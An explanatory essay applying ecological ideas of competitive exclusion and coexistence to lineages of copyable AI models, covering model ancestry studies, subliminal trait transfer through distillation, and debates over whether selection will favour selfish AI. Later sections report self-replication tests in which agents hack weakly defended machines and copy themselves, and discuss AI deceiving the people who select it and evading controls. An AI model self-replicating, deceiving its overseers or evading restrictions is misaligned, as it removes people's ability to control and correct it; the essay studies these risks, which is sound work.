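# Competitive exclusion and coexistence among lineages of copyable AI systems

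## What do exclusion and coexistence mean for AI lineages?

In ecology, competitive exclusion is the loss of all but one competitor when they all depend on the same limiting resource in the same way. In stable coexistence, each competitor recovers when it becomes rare, so none drives another out. Ecologists developed both ideas to explain why some species live side by side and others do not. The ideas may also apply to AI systems, because a trained model is a file of numbers that people or programs can copy, modify and copy again, and every running copy uses computing power, electricity and money.

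### The basic terms

A *lineage* is an AI system and the copies and modified versions descended from it. Suppose a company publishes a model, a hospital retrains it on medical notes, and a hobbyist shrinks it to run on a laptop. All three versions belong to one lineage, though deciding when a heavily altered descendant counts as a new lineage requires explicit rules.

A *replicating population* is a set of systems whose numbers change because someone or something copies or removes existing members. The copies of several models running in a data centre form such a population if the operator starts another copy of whichever model has users waiting and shuts down idle copies. The models need no goals for this to happen. Bardi makes this point in *The Limits to AIs*, a speculative blog essay whose byline also credits the chatbot Claude, using the example of bacteria, which compete without any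 purpose. Selection needs replicators that vary and that differ in how well they persist. For AI, Bardi counts model weights (the trained numbers), architectures and training methods as the replicators, and notes that people still do the selecting when they choose which models to deploy. The essay offers no data and is mostly about a different question, AI competing with humanity for land, but this part of its reasoning does not depend on the rest.

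The *niche* of a lineage is the resources, customers and conditions it depends on, together with its effect on them. A small model that runs on a phone depends on the phone's memory and on users who have a poor connection or want privacy. A large model in a data centre depends on specialised chips and on customers with harder problems. The two niches overlap where a customer could use either model, and each customer one model takes changes the conditions for the other.

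*Fitness* is the rate at which a lineage's copies multiply relative to those of its rivals. It does not measure intelligence or quality. If the number of copies of a cheap, mediocre model doubles every month while that of a better model doubles every three months, the mediocre model has the higher fitness.

Selection is *frequency-dependent* when a lineage's fitness depends on how common it is. The dependence is positive if being common helps, for example because programmers write most of their tools for the most widely used model and those tools bring in more users. If criminals concentrate on finding weaknesses in the most widely used model and leave obscure ones alone, rarity helps and the dependence is negative.

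### Gause's cultures and Hardin's principle

The best-known experiments on exclusion used *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause asked whether two species that had together taken up all the food in a tube would settle into a balance or one would drive the other out.

Gause put twenty *Paramecium aurelia*, twenty *Paramecium caudatum*, or twenty of each into tubes holding five cubic centimetres of salt solution. The bacteria they ate did not multiply in the solution, so he controlled the food supply. Each day he centrifuged the tubes, drew off the old liquid and added a fresh ration of bacteria. He also removed a tenth of the contents each day, counted the animals in it and destroyed them. Because *aurelia* is only about two fifths the size of *caudatum*, he compared the species by total volume rather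 than number.

Each species multiplied and then levelled off when grown alone. When the two were grown together, both increased for about a week, and then *Paramecium caudatum* dwindled. In Gause's further trials under these conditions, one species always displaced the other entirely.

Gause worked out why in a second series, with cleaner liquid and less food. On the same ration *aurelia* alone reached a volume of 105 units and *caudatum* only 64, so a unit of *caudatum* used about 1.64 times as much food as a unit of *aurelia*. On the fifth day the mixed tubes held roughly 25 units of *caudatum* and 65 of *aurelia*, which together used as much food as 25 × 1.64 + 65 = 106 units of *aurelia*, almost exactly what the ration could support. The species had been competing for unclaimed food until then, but now each could grow only by taking food from the other. The daily sample removed a tenth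 of both populations, which freed some food, and *aurelia*, whose coefficient of multiplication was 1.12 against 0.79 for *caudatum*, grew back by more than it had lost. Over many days this eliminated *caudatum*.

The winner depended on the conditions. In Gause's trials without this bacterium, whose waste products had held *caudatum* back, *caudatum* multiplied faster but *aurelia* tolerated accumulated waste better, so either could have the advantage. *Caudatum* also persisted alongside a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*. Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* attributes the difference to diet: *caudatum* and *aurelia* both fed mainly on floating bacteria, whereas *bursaria* fed mainly on yeast.

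Later ecologists named the general rule after Gause, although he never formulated it. In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, the American biologist Garrett Hardin (1960) traced the label to English ecologists, above all David Lack, whose view of the Galápagos finches changed under the influence of Gause's work. Hardin pointed out that the naturalist Joseph Grinnell had stated the idea clearly in 1904, and that Gause himself credited the theory to the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Gause's book supports this. He does write that similar species scarcely ever occupy similar niches, but he treats this as something zoologists already accepted, and he presents the inevitable victory of the stronger competitor as a result of other people's equations.

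Hardin summarized the exclusion principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". He meant that if two populations that do not interbreed live in exactly the same way in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually replace the other. He thought there would always be some difference in growth rate in practice, because no two things in the real world are precisely equal.

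The other two conditions are harder to meet, for AI systems as much as for animals. Two chatbots that rent the same chips and sell the same service to the same customers come close to meeting both. A model sold only in a country that bars foreign services does not share a territory with the barred models.

Hardin thought it possible that the competitive exclusion principle came from economics. He quoted the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who argued in 1883 that when two merchants sell identical goods, whichever of them cuts the price takes all the trade. Simha et al. (2022) likewise observe that Hardin justified the principle with the conventional economics of his day. This makes it more reasonable to apply the principle to products in a market, but it also makes the agreement between ecology and economics weaker evidence, since one field may have borrowed from the other. Hardin added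 that people who understand where unrestrained competition leads usually try to stop it. Sellers form cartels or bring out slightly different products protected by patents, and governments pass laws against monopoly. AI developers and their regulators have these options, unlike competing species of *Paramecium*.

No single observation could refute the principle. If two similar species persist together, an ecologist who believes in exclusion will conclude that they must differ in some unnoticed way. Hardin admitted this circularity but defended it by comparing the principle to Newton's first law of motion, which nobody can test in isolation either, since every real body is subject to some force. He argued that scientists test a whole model that includes the law. A reply in the same journal a few months later, *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), saw little justification for the principle as usually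 formulated and warned that so "trite" a maxim might lead researchers to neglect important evidence.

The same worry applies to AI. Saying that two models must have different niches because both survive explains nothing until someone identifies the difference and shows that it matters. More modestly, the principle can guide the search for an explanation. When several lineages persist, either at least one of Hardin's conditions does not hold or the replacement is not finished.

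### Why scarcity matters

Gause noted that competition can be severe during a seasonal food shortage and almost absent when food is plentiful. *Competition*, an NC State textbook chapter, defines competition as occurring when two organisms both need something in limited supply. Exclusion also requires that they share every resource they need.

Copies of rival AI systems can likewise multiply at the same time while computing power and income are plentiful. In an invented case, two lineages start with 1,000 copies each, and one grows by 10 per cent a month while the other grows by 5 per cent. After two years the first has about 9,850 copies and the second about 3,225. The slower lineage's share has fallen from half of the total to a quarter, but it has more than tripled in size and is under no threat while resources stay plentiful.

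The situation changes once an extra copy barely covers its running cost. Suppose a copy costs $2 an hour to run and customers will pay $5 for an hour of its work. Operators gain by starting more copies, which use up the best-paid work and lower the price until, at $2, another copy would make no profit. A rival lineage that does the same work for $1.50 an hour can still expand, pushing the price below $2, and then every copy of the more expensive lineage loses money. If chips run out before customers do, the rent on chips rises until it has much the same effect. An owner with enough money can keep a losing lineage running for a while, but its survival then depends on how long the owner will accept the losses.

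Competition depends on which input runs short. Gause took from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann the idea that living things compete only for the "narrow link", the scarce input. Boltzmann thought this was usable solar energy, since minerals were abundant. Relieving one shortage can expose another. Gause cites foresters' counts of fir trees near Leningrad, which showed fiercer competition on good soil than on bad. Between the ages of twenty and sixty, 5,600 trunks on a given area thinned to 1,300 dominant ones on the best soil, while 8,400 thinned to 2,780 on the worst. Trees on rich ground grew faster and closed over one another sooner, so they ran short of light. Cheaper chips might similarly lead AI lineages to compete sooner for customers or electricity.

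### Telling coexistence from slow replacement

On the fifth day, both species in Gause's tubes were thriving, and a snapshot would not have shown that one would eventually die out. Similarly, a count of the AI models on the market doesn't show which ones will disappear, and this problem gets worse as the rivals become more alike.

Hardin imagined a bank with two depositors, one earning 2 per cent compound interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank seizes one million, taking from each in proportion to what he holds. The seizures represent a finite environment. Eventually the depositor with the higher rate has everything. Hardin did not calculate how long this takes. If the two begin with equal sums and interest compounds yearly, the depositor with the higher rate holds 50.02 per cent of the money after ten years and needs some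 47,000 years to reach 99 per cent. For most practical purposes the two accounts coexist, although in principle one is always replacing the other.

Ecologists therefore define stable coexistence by whether competitors recover from setbacks. Broekman et al. (2019) describe it as the long-term persistence of several competitors, each of which can recover if something reduces it to low density. *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (Chesson, 2000) measures it by the long-term rate of that recovery. The resulting test, growth when rare, is whether a competitor introduced in small numbers among established rivals increases. *Does deterministic coexistence theory matter in a finite world* (Schreiber, 2022) defines this technically as the growth rate per individual at vanishingly low density while the other competitors are at equilibrium.

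With two lineages, A and B, the test must be run on each. If a few copies of A increase in a market full of B, and a few copies of B increase in a market full of A, the lineages coexist because neither can eliminate the other. If only A passes, A replaces B, however long that takes. Hardin's less favoured depositor fails the test because his share would keep shrinking even if his balance were cut to a hundred dollars.

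The test is less reliable when rarity is itself a handicap, a case that Schreiber excludes in stating the two-competitor rule. A new model with few users may attract few tools and little feedback and so die out, even though it would have survived had it started with many. Its failure would then be due to a barrier to entry rather than to being an inferior competitor. The theory also treats populations as infinitely divisible, whereas a lineage down to its last few copies can vanish because one server fails. Schreiber says it is largely unknown how well the theory's measures predict how long coexistence lasts in finite systems.

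The requirement that rivals be at equilibrium is probably the hardest to satisfy. In Gause's mixed tubes, *caudatum* at first multiplied slightly better than it did alone, but it was still the species that died out. Its early growth showed only that there was food left over. A new AI model's gain in users while the whole market is expanding is equally weak evidence of how it will fare against its rivals. Cases are informative when capacity or income has stopped growing, or when someone can separate a lineage's gain from the general expansion.

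A common hope about advanced AI is that if many systems exist, some of them will detect, resist or outbid any that misbehaves. This requires many independent lineages that last. A million running copies of one model offer little protection, because any fault in one copy is likely to be in the others as well. Lineages that are slowly being replaced offer protection only for a time, and it weakens before the last rival disappears, since a competitor with 1 per cent of the computing power may be unable to check one with 90 per cent. Persistence alone would not be enough, because rivals can collude or share a weakness inherited from common training data.

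## What counts as one lineage?

Rival AI systems can check one another only if they are independent, so it matters which models count as one lineage. Developers make new models from old ones in several ways that do not all pass on the same things, which complicates the biologist's rule of grouping a model with the one it came from.

### How models inherit traits

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. The developer starts with all of the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly. Some developers leave the original weights alone and train only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that traces ancestry by comparing samples of two models' weights. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers with identical proportions and about 0 for unrelated ones. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Meta's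 Llama 2, scored 0.9998 against its parent. Each fine-tuned model has one parent, so its ancestry still fits a family tree. But near-identical weights don't guarantee near-identical behaviour, because developers fine-tune a model to change how it answers.

Quantization stores the same weights with fewer digits so that the model fits in less memory. In the same tests, a four-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Such a copy is close to a clone, though at four bits the tool can't reliably distinguish a quantized copy from a light fine-tune.

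Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them, so a merge has several parents and the family tree becomes a network. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) therefore maps models as a graph in which a model can have several parents but can't be its own ancestor. In the paper's data, merging was about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models. Merges are easier to assign to a lineage if each lineage begins with a base model, meaning one trained from random starting weights. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the parents of a merge are usually fine-tunes of the same base, which keeps the merge within one lineage.

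Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can start from fresh random weights, differ in size and belong to a competitor. It may acquire many of the teacher's skills and habits without inheriting any of its weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, count such a student as unrelated to its teacher even if it mimics the outputs perfectly. A developer can also fine-tune one company's model on the outputs of another company's model, which produces a model with weights from one family and some behaviour from another.

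### Family trees on Hugging Face

The largest study of inheritance among models, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), relies on what developers report. The researchers collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. Developers who upload a modified model can name its parent in a tag, and the researchers joined these tags into family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants. The base model had eighteen children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies, and only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own. Some models in the dataset were nearly forty generations below their base.

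Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata as its DNA. This short record lists the model's licence, languages, task, software library and other tags. They turned each record into a list of term frequencies, gave rare terms more weight, and measured the cosine similarity between lists. They found the same broad pattern with two other text measures, and with all three measures on model cards, the longer descriptions that accompany many models.

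For this comparison, Laufer and colleagues used only fine-tuning links, of which there were 191,072. They omitted adapters and quantized copies because these rarely have descendants. They also omitted merges, which most directly challenge the idea of a family tree, because a model with two parents does not fit in one. They found merges to be much rarer than other kinds of descendant, but they expect that if merging spreads, nearly all models could end up in one connected network.

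Models in the same family had more similar metadata than random pairs, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. If children mutated at random, siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent. Instead, children tended to change in the same direction.

Licences show this drift most clearly. About 15 per cent of 320,065 recorded inheritances involved a change of licence. Laufer and colleagues found an order for the twenty most common licences in which 84 per cent of the changes went in the same direction, compared with about half if the changes were random. Licences mostly changed from restrictive or commercial ones, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. The conference version of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* adds that these changes often violate the terms of the parent's licence.

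Base models tended to be listed with many languages, while their descendants were listed with one or a few, usually including English. Model cards roughly halved in length from parent to child, and about 30 per cent of derivative models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

Laufer and colleagues suggest that market demand for English and a preference for openness drive these changes. Part of the sibling result may come from fine-tuning software, which fills in some of the documentation automatically. Two children made with the same tool could therefore carry the same tags regardless of their weights.

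Metadata also cannot show what a model does. Changing a model's licence tag does not change its weights, and a model listed as English-only may still answer in French. A fine-tune that makes a model ignore safety instructions could have the same metadata as one that improves its spelling. Ancestry records are also incomplete. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30 per cent of models on the site listed a parent. The study is therefore strong evidence of how developers label and reuse models, but it provides little evidence about whether models inherit capabilities or dispositions from their parents.

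### Hidden inheritance through training data

Distillation can pass on traits that nobody meant to copy, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) followed the same design in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They instructed a teacher model to love cats, for example, and had it generate number sequences. After filtering out references to the trait, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, on 10,000 examples. They then asked this student fifty questions, such as what its favourite animal was, and its answers often matched the teacher's preference.

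Blank and colleagues attribute this transfer mainly to a single direction in the model's internal activations. The instruction pushes the teacher's activations that way, and training on the teacher's numbers pushes the student's in nearly the same way. Resetting the student's activations along this direction to their original values removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. Different models represent the same concept differently, which would explain why the original experiments found no transfer between models with different starting weights. In a test on unrelated models, shifting OLMo's activations along its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting number sequences from a Qwen model with the same trait.

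The effect depends on how the student is trained and tested. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a Qwen student with an adapter of rank 32 (rank is a measure of the adapter's size) raised the rate at which it named wolves from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent. At rank 512 the rate was 10.3 per cent, and training all the weights instead of an adapter removed the effect. Testing the rank-32 student without the opening instructions used in training removed most of the effect, cutting the rate to 12.9 per cent.

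The word "artifact" now looks too strong. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, obtained the effect at every adapter rank and with full fine-tuning after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data. The effect is still fragile, though, and *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports that small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppress the transfer.

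Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then tested whether subliminal learning requires teacher and student to share an origin. They used small research models, mainly from the Pythia family, and varied the starting weights, training data order and architecture. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the teacher's animal preference. The table gives the share of students that assigned the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, and how far those students typically exceeded their own matched controls.

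| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these results were well above chance, so transfer does not require common ancestry, but common ancestry made it much stronger. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found substantially weaker transfer across models than within one.

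Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a shared model in a second kind of distillation, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Part of the explanation is that the teacher's probabilities cover animal names even where the text mentions no animals. In tests where the researchers removed those names from the training signal, the transfer fell sharply.

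The inherited trait is not always an exact copy. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. A trait can also carry over from one medium to another. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), a student acquired a preference for an animal from number sequences, and this preference also made the animal more common in generated images.

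Most of this work concerns harmless preferences for animals, trees or colours, often in models far smaller than commercial ones. Tang and colleagues report that their strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the students' general language ability. The experiments show that one lineage can influence another without sharing weights, but not that complex goals can be transferred this way.

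### Recovering ancestry from weights

Where developers have not recorded a model's parents, researchers may still be able to identify them from its weights. Thakur and Khoury multiply together the weight matrices within each block of a network, subtract a pattern that training produces in every network of this type, and compare what remains across models. Related models score near 1 and independent ones near 0. On small test models, every fine-tuned, pruned, quantized or adapter-merged descendant scored higher than every independent or distilled model. The method also correctly identified which three of ten public models were related to Llama 2. It does not show which of two related models came first.

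Bin Adil and Aamir's tool downloads only a small part of each model and compares it with a library of known bases. It identified the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and produced no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs, but the benchmark is small and the tool's makers assembled it. The tool can also estimate the proportions in which models were merged. For Monarch-7B, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with the 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 that the model's maker had published. It failed to match SOLAR-10.7B to its parent because the developers had expanded the model from 32 layers to 48.

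Other methods try to determine which model descends from which. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes one called MoTHer, which links models with similar weights and uses the prevalence of extreme values to decide which is the parent. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that subtle differences between siblings can cause errors in MoTHer's results. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a method that needs no weights, only the probabilities a model assigns to text. Fine-tuning usually makes the training text more probable, so a rise in that probability from one model to another suggests that the first is the parent.

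Similar weights do not always mean shared ancestry. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared the overall size of the weights in each layer for more than 110 pairs of models. These profiles were most similar between models with a common base and least similar between independent models. Models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe, such as the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, fell in between.

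Whether two models share a lineage matters in accusations of copying. In 2025 an anonymous group compared how the spread of weights varied from layer to layer in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and reported a correlation of 0.927. Unrelated pairs of models usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Models trained with the same recipe can have similar layer profiles, so such a correlation is weaker evidence of copying than a match between individual weights.

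### Four criteria, four counts

Descent of weights is one way to decide which models form a lineage. The alternatives are similar behaviour, a common operator and common goals, and each predicts something different about competition:

- **Descent of weights** shows where a flaw in a base model may reappear. Outsiders can test for it with the weights or, by one proposed method, with only the probabilities a model assigns to text. This criterion misses distillation into a fresh model.
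- **Similar behaviour** shows which models customers could substitute for one another, and so which compete most directly. It also bears on shared errors, a matter for the discussion of whether dominant lineages attract enemies.
- **A common operator** controls the money and chips behind several models and can withdraw them all at once. An open-weight model may have thousands of operators.
- **Common goals** matter most for whether rivals would restrain each other or collude. They are also the hardest to observe, and they need not follow the weights. Two copies of one model can bargain for opposite sides of a sale.

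The criteria classify existing models differently. The two Qwen2.5 models come from the same company and recipe, but Laufer and colleagues would place them in separate family trees, as they did with two sizes of Qwen1.5, because each is a separate base model. Zephyr descends from Mistral 7B, but a different group fine-tuned it.

The criterion for what counts as one lineage can considerably change a measure of diversity. One such measure, the effective number of lineages, is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Suppose four models, each counted as a lineage, hold 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of running copies. The squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so the effective number is 3.3. If the four models had equal shares, it would be 4.

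Now suppose that these models, A to D, have separate base weights, but that B's developer distilled it from A. A's developer also built C. A has a hidden tendency to favour its developer's products. B acquired this tendency through distillation, and A's developer trained it into C. D has no connection with the others.

| Criterion | Models that count as one | Shares (%) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
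| Descent of weights | none | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3.3 |
| Similar behaviour | A and B | 70, 20, 10 | 1.9 |
| Common operator | A and C | 60, 30, 10 | 2.2 |
| Common goals | A, B and C | 90, 10 | 1.2 |

Combining large models into one lineage changes the effective number more than combining small ones. If C and D were the only related pair, the effective number would still be 2.9.

Descent of weights is the most workable default, because it has a clear starting point in the base model and researchers can often test it. It gives an effective number of 3.3, which would be reasonable for someone worried about a defect hidden in one model's weights. A regulator worried about a single company's failure should use 2.2. For anyone relying on these models to expose one another's bias towards a product, the effective number is 1.2, because only D lacks the bias and it accounts for a tenth of the copies.

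## Does it matter who decides which AI systems are copied?

The number of lineages that will last matters more than the number that exist at one moment, and it depends on why some systems multiply and others disappear. The organisms in Gause's tubes divided when they had eaten enough, but most AI systems multiply only when a person or company decides to run another copy. A sceptic could therefore say that ecology is no help in understanding them.

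Competition theory does not depend on who makes the copies. Gause's explanation would have worked equally well if a technician had added an animal whenever a tube had food to spare. Likewise, the number of copies of a model can rise and fall with its income whether an engineer or a program starts them. But who decides which systems are copied affects which traits make a lineage grow and whether anyone can overrule the result.

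### Hendrycks's case for natural selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection: members of a population vary, later members resemble the earlier ones they derive from, and some variants propagate faster than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI development will meet all three.

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, expects variation because abilities will probably spread gradually through many systems, and because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. He counts resemblance as inheritance, so a model trained from scratch with its predecessor's architecture and data inherits from it, even though they share no weights. Systems differ in fitness because developers keep improving products that sell and competitors imitate them.

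His example is the web browser. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Microsoft still has a browser, so a count of brands would not show the loss of its old lineage.

Hendrycks rests the three conditions on the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

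w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the trait's value in each system, w is the number of successors that system leaves, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a system and its successors. A bar or E marks an average, and Cov is the covariance, which is negative when systems with more of the trait leave fewer successors.

In a hypothetical data centre, half the copies refuse risky requests (z = 1) and half comply (z = 0). Each refusing copy leaves one successor and each complying copy leaves three, so the average number of successors, w, is 2. The covariance between w and z is −0.5, and dividing it by 2 gives a change of −0.25, so the share that refuses drops from 50 to 25 per cent. If the operator retrains a third of the complying copies' successors to refuse, this adds 0.5, which cancels the covariance, and the share stays at 50 per cent. The arithmetic is the same whoever does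 the copying and retraining.

Hendrycks predicts that an agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" will tend to do better than one that must never break it, because it has more options, and that firms will therefore copy it. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. This could happen quickly because AI generations can be very short.

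Hendrycks's argument for variation better explains why many AI systems would exist than why they would persist. He notes that mixed seed protects a field from a single disease, and infers that a varied AI population will be more resilient and so propagate more. But farmers mix seed on purpose, and without a farmer the fastest-growing variety can take over the field even if that leaves the crop more vulnerable to disease. Hendrycks himself stresses elsewhere in the paper that evolution does not work for the good of the species.

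### Breeders and ecosystems

Who selects is a central question in *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 PNAS paper by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The paper defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In *breeder* scenarios, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in *ecosystem* scenarios, selection arises in an open environment without that control.

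Breeder selection is already common. Engineers have used genetic algorithms since the 1960s to generate variants of a solution and keep the best. Developers refine prompts and models in similar cycles. The examples of ecosystem selection are experimental, such as Tierra, a program whose digital organisms compete for memory and processing time.

Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving towards the ecosystem end. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, noting that this system scores its agents on sets of coding problems chosen by people, so people still determine which agents leave descendants.

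Müller and colleagues think humans may not keep control of AI breeding, for reasons set out in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect people's ability to manage them, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which people rely on to stay in control. Imperfect restrictions add a second danger, because systems that evade them keep multiplying, as antibiotic-resistant bacteria do. As a remedy, the researchers propose complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Such control could preserve many lineages or eliminate all but one, depending on who held it.

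### The argument over domestication

Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and that many breeds are meek and obedient because people stopped aggressive animals from reproducing. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

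On one account, AI systems are domesticated if humans control their reproduction. Current AI is domesticated by that standard, since GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself and competing in the wild. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed highly lethal ones while fully controlling which ones it copied.

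Boudry and Friederich argue that commercial pressure doesn't make selection blind either. Aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They concede that AI has far more uses than either technology, and that its makers understand much less about how it works. They also agree with Hendrycks that systems that "go feral", copying themselves and competing for computing time and money without supervision, could be a grave danger.

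Boudry repeated the case in a letter to PNAS, published in July 2026 with a response from the original authors. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note that he agrees uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, so the disagreement is mostly about how close it is. They argue that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and that tests of that behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that an AI able to deceive gains leverage over the people selecting it, and that the stakes are high enough to justify acting before the evidence is complete.

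Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged dogs by outward traits for millennia without understanding genetics. He also objects that delaying a useful technology as a precaution can do more harm than the technology would.

The dog comparison is weakest on deception, because a dog can't work out the breeder's criteria and act accordingly. Boudry and Friederich accept that an intelligent agent might do so, but say it would already need selfish aims, so deception is a poor explanation of how selfishness evolves. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it is little help to a developer whose tests a model has learned to pass. Boudry's other example, that chess programs have become far stronger without becoming harder to control, is also limited, because strength at chess doesn't include any understanding of the people who run the program.

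### Do many selectors produce many kinds?

Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control over copying. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model cheaply, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry replies that breeding was rarely directed centrally. Thousands of people, often without any plan, produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds. He argues that AI is less likely to converge on one selfish type if many selectors with different criteria shape it, just as people bred dogs in many directions.

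How well having many selectors preserves diversity depends on how much their criteria differ. If a thousand hospitals want a model that understands medical notes and a thousand games studios want one that writes dialogue, each lineage has customers the other cannot serve, and would win them back after a setback. But if all two thousand choose the cheapest adequate model, they will copy the same lineage, as a single breeder with that criterion would. The same happens if one general model becomes better and cheaper at both jobs.

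AI customers may also be less loyal than dog breeders. A company can switch AI suppliers to save money, but someone who loves poodles does not switch to greyhounds because they are cheaper. Breeders can also keep breeds apart by controlling which animals mate, while AI developers constantly borrow from one another. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that this borrowing tangles the lines of descent.

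The Hugging Face records give some reason to doubt that decentralised selection must lead in many directions. Laufer and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to change in the same way, and that most licence changes followed a single order. This evidence concerns labels and documentation, so it weakens Boudry's inference without refuting it. In his analogy, all dog breeds still belong to one species, and a thousand specialised models built from one base may likewise share its hidden flaws.

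Müller and colleagues have the stronger case on control. They point out that platforms may select for engagement and attackers for offensive ability, even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry calls this breeding by people with bad motives, which reasonably describes where the selection comes from. But nobody can recall every copy of a published model, whereas a company can withdraw a model that only it runs. When there are many breeders, there may be no one able to rescue a declining lineage or stop a growing one, as in an ecosystem.

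### When could a system become a lineage without human help?

The distinction between breeding and ecology will be hard to govern without measurable thresholds, according to Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS. They propose checking a deployed system for five properties:

- It can start new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other modifications persist in later versions.
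- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- Rewards, market performance, survival or evasion of controls favour some variants over others.
- It can act on its environment through browsers, cloud services, robots or similar means.

Under the letter's proposal, developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, adapters and merges. Tracking weights alone would miss some inherited differences, since two agents can run identical weights and still pass on different instructions. The proposed limits include bans on autonomous acquisition of cloud computing and unsupervised self-deployment, but the letter doesn't specify how much persistence or variation would be too much.

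Researchers have made the most progress in testing whether a system can copy itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, including its weights and software, on other machines without human supervision.

RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, divided self-replication into skills such as obtaining resources and keeping a copy running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 families of tasks. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of about 7 per cent per attempt is enough to give those odds. RepliBench never tested the skills together from start to finish.

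*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study by the security group Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in a controlled network. Success rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, and some copies made further copies. The researchers had left the target machines weakly defended and told the agents which ones to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, an outside security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He expects that even moderate monitoring would make the results much less alarming, partly because moving such large files attracts attention.

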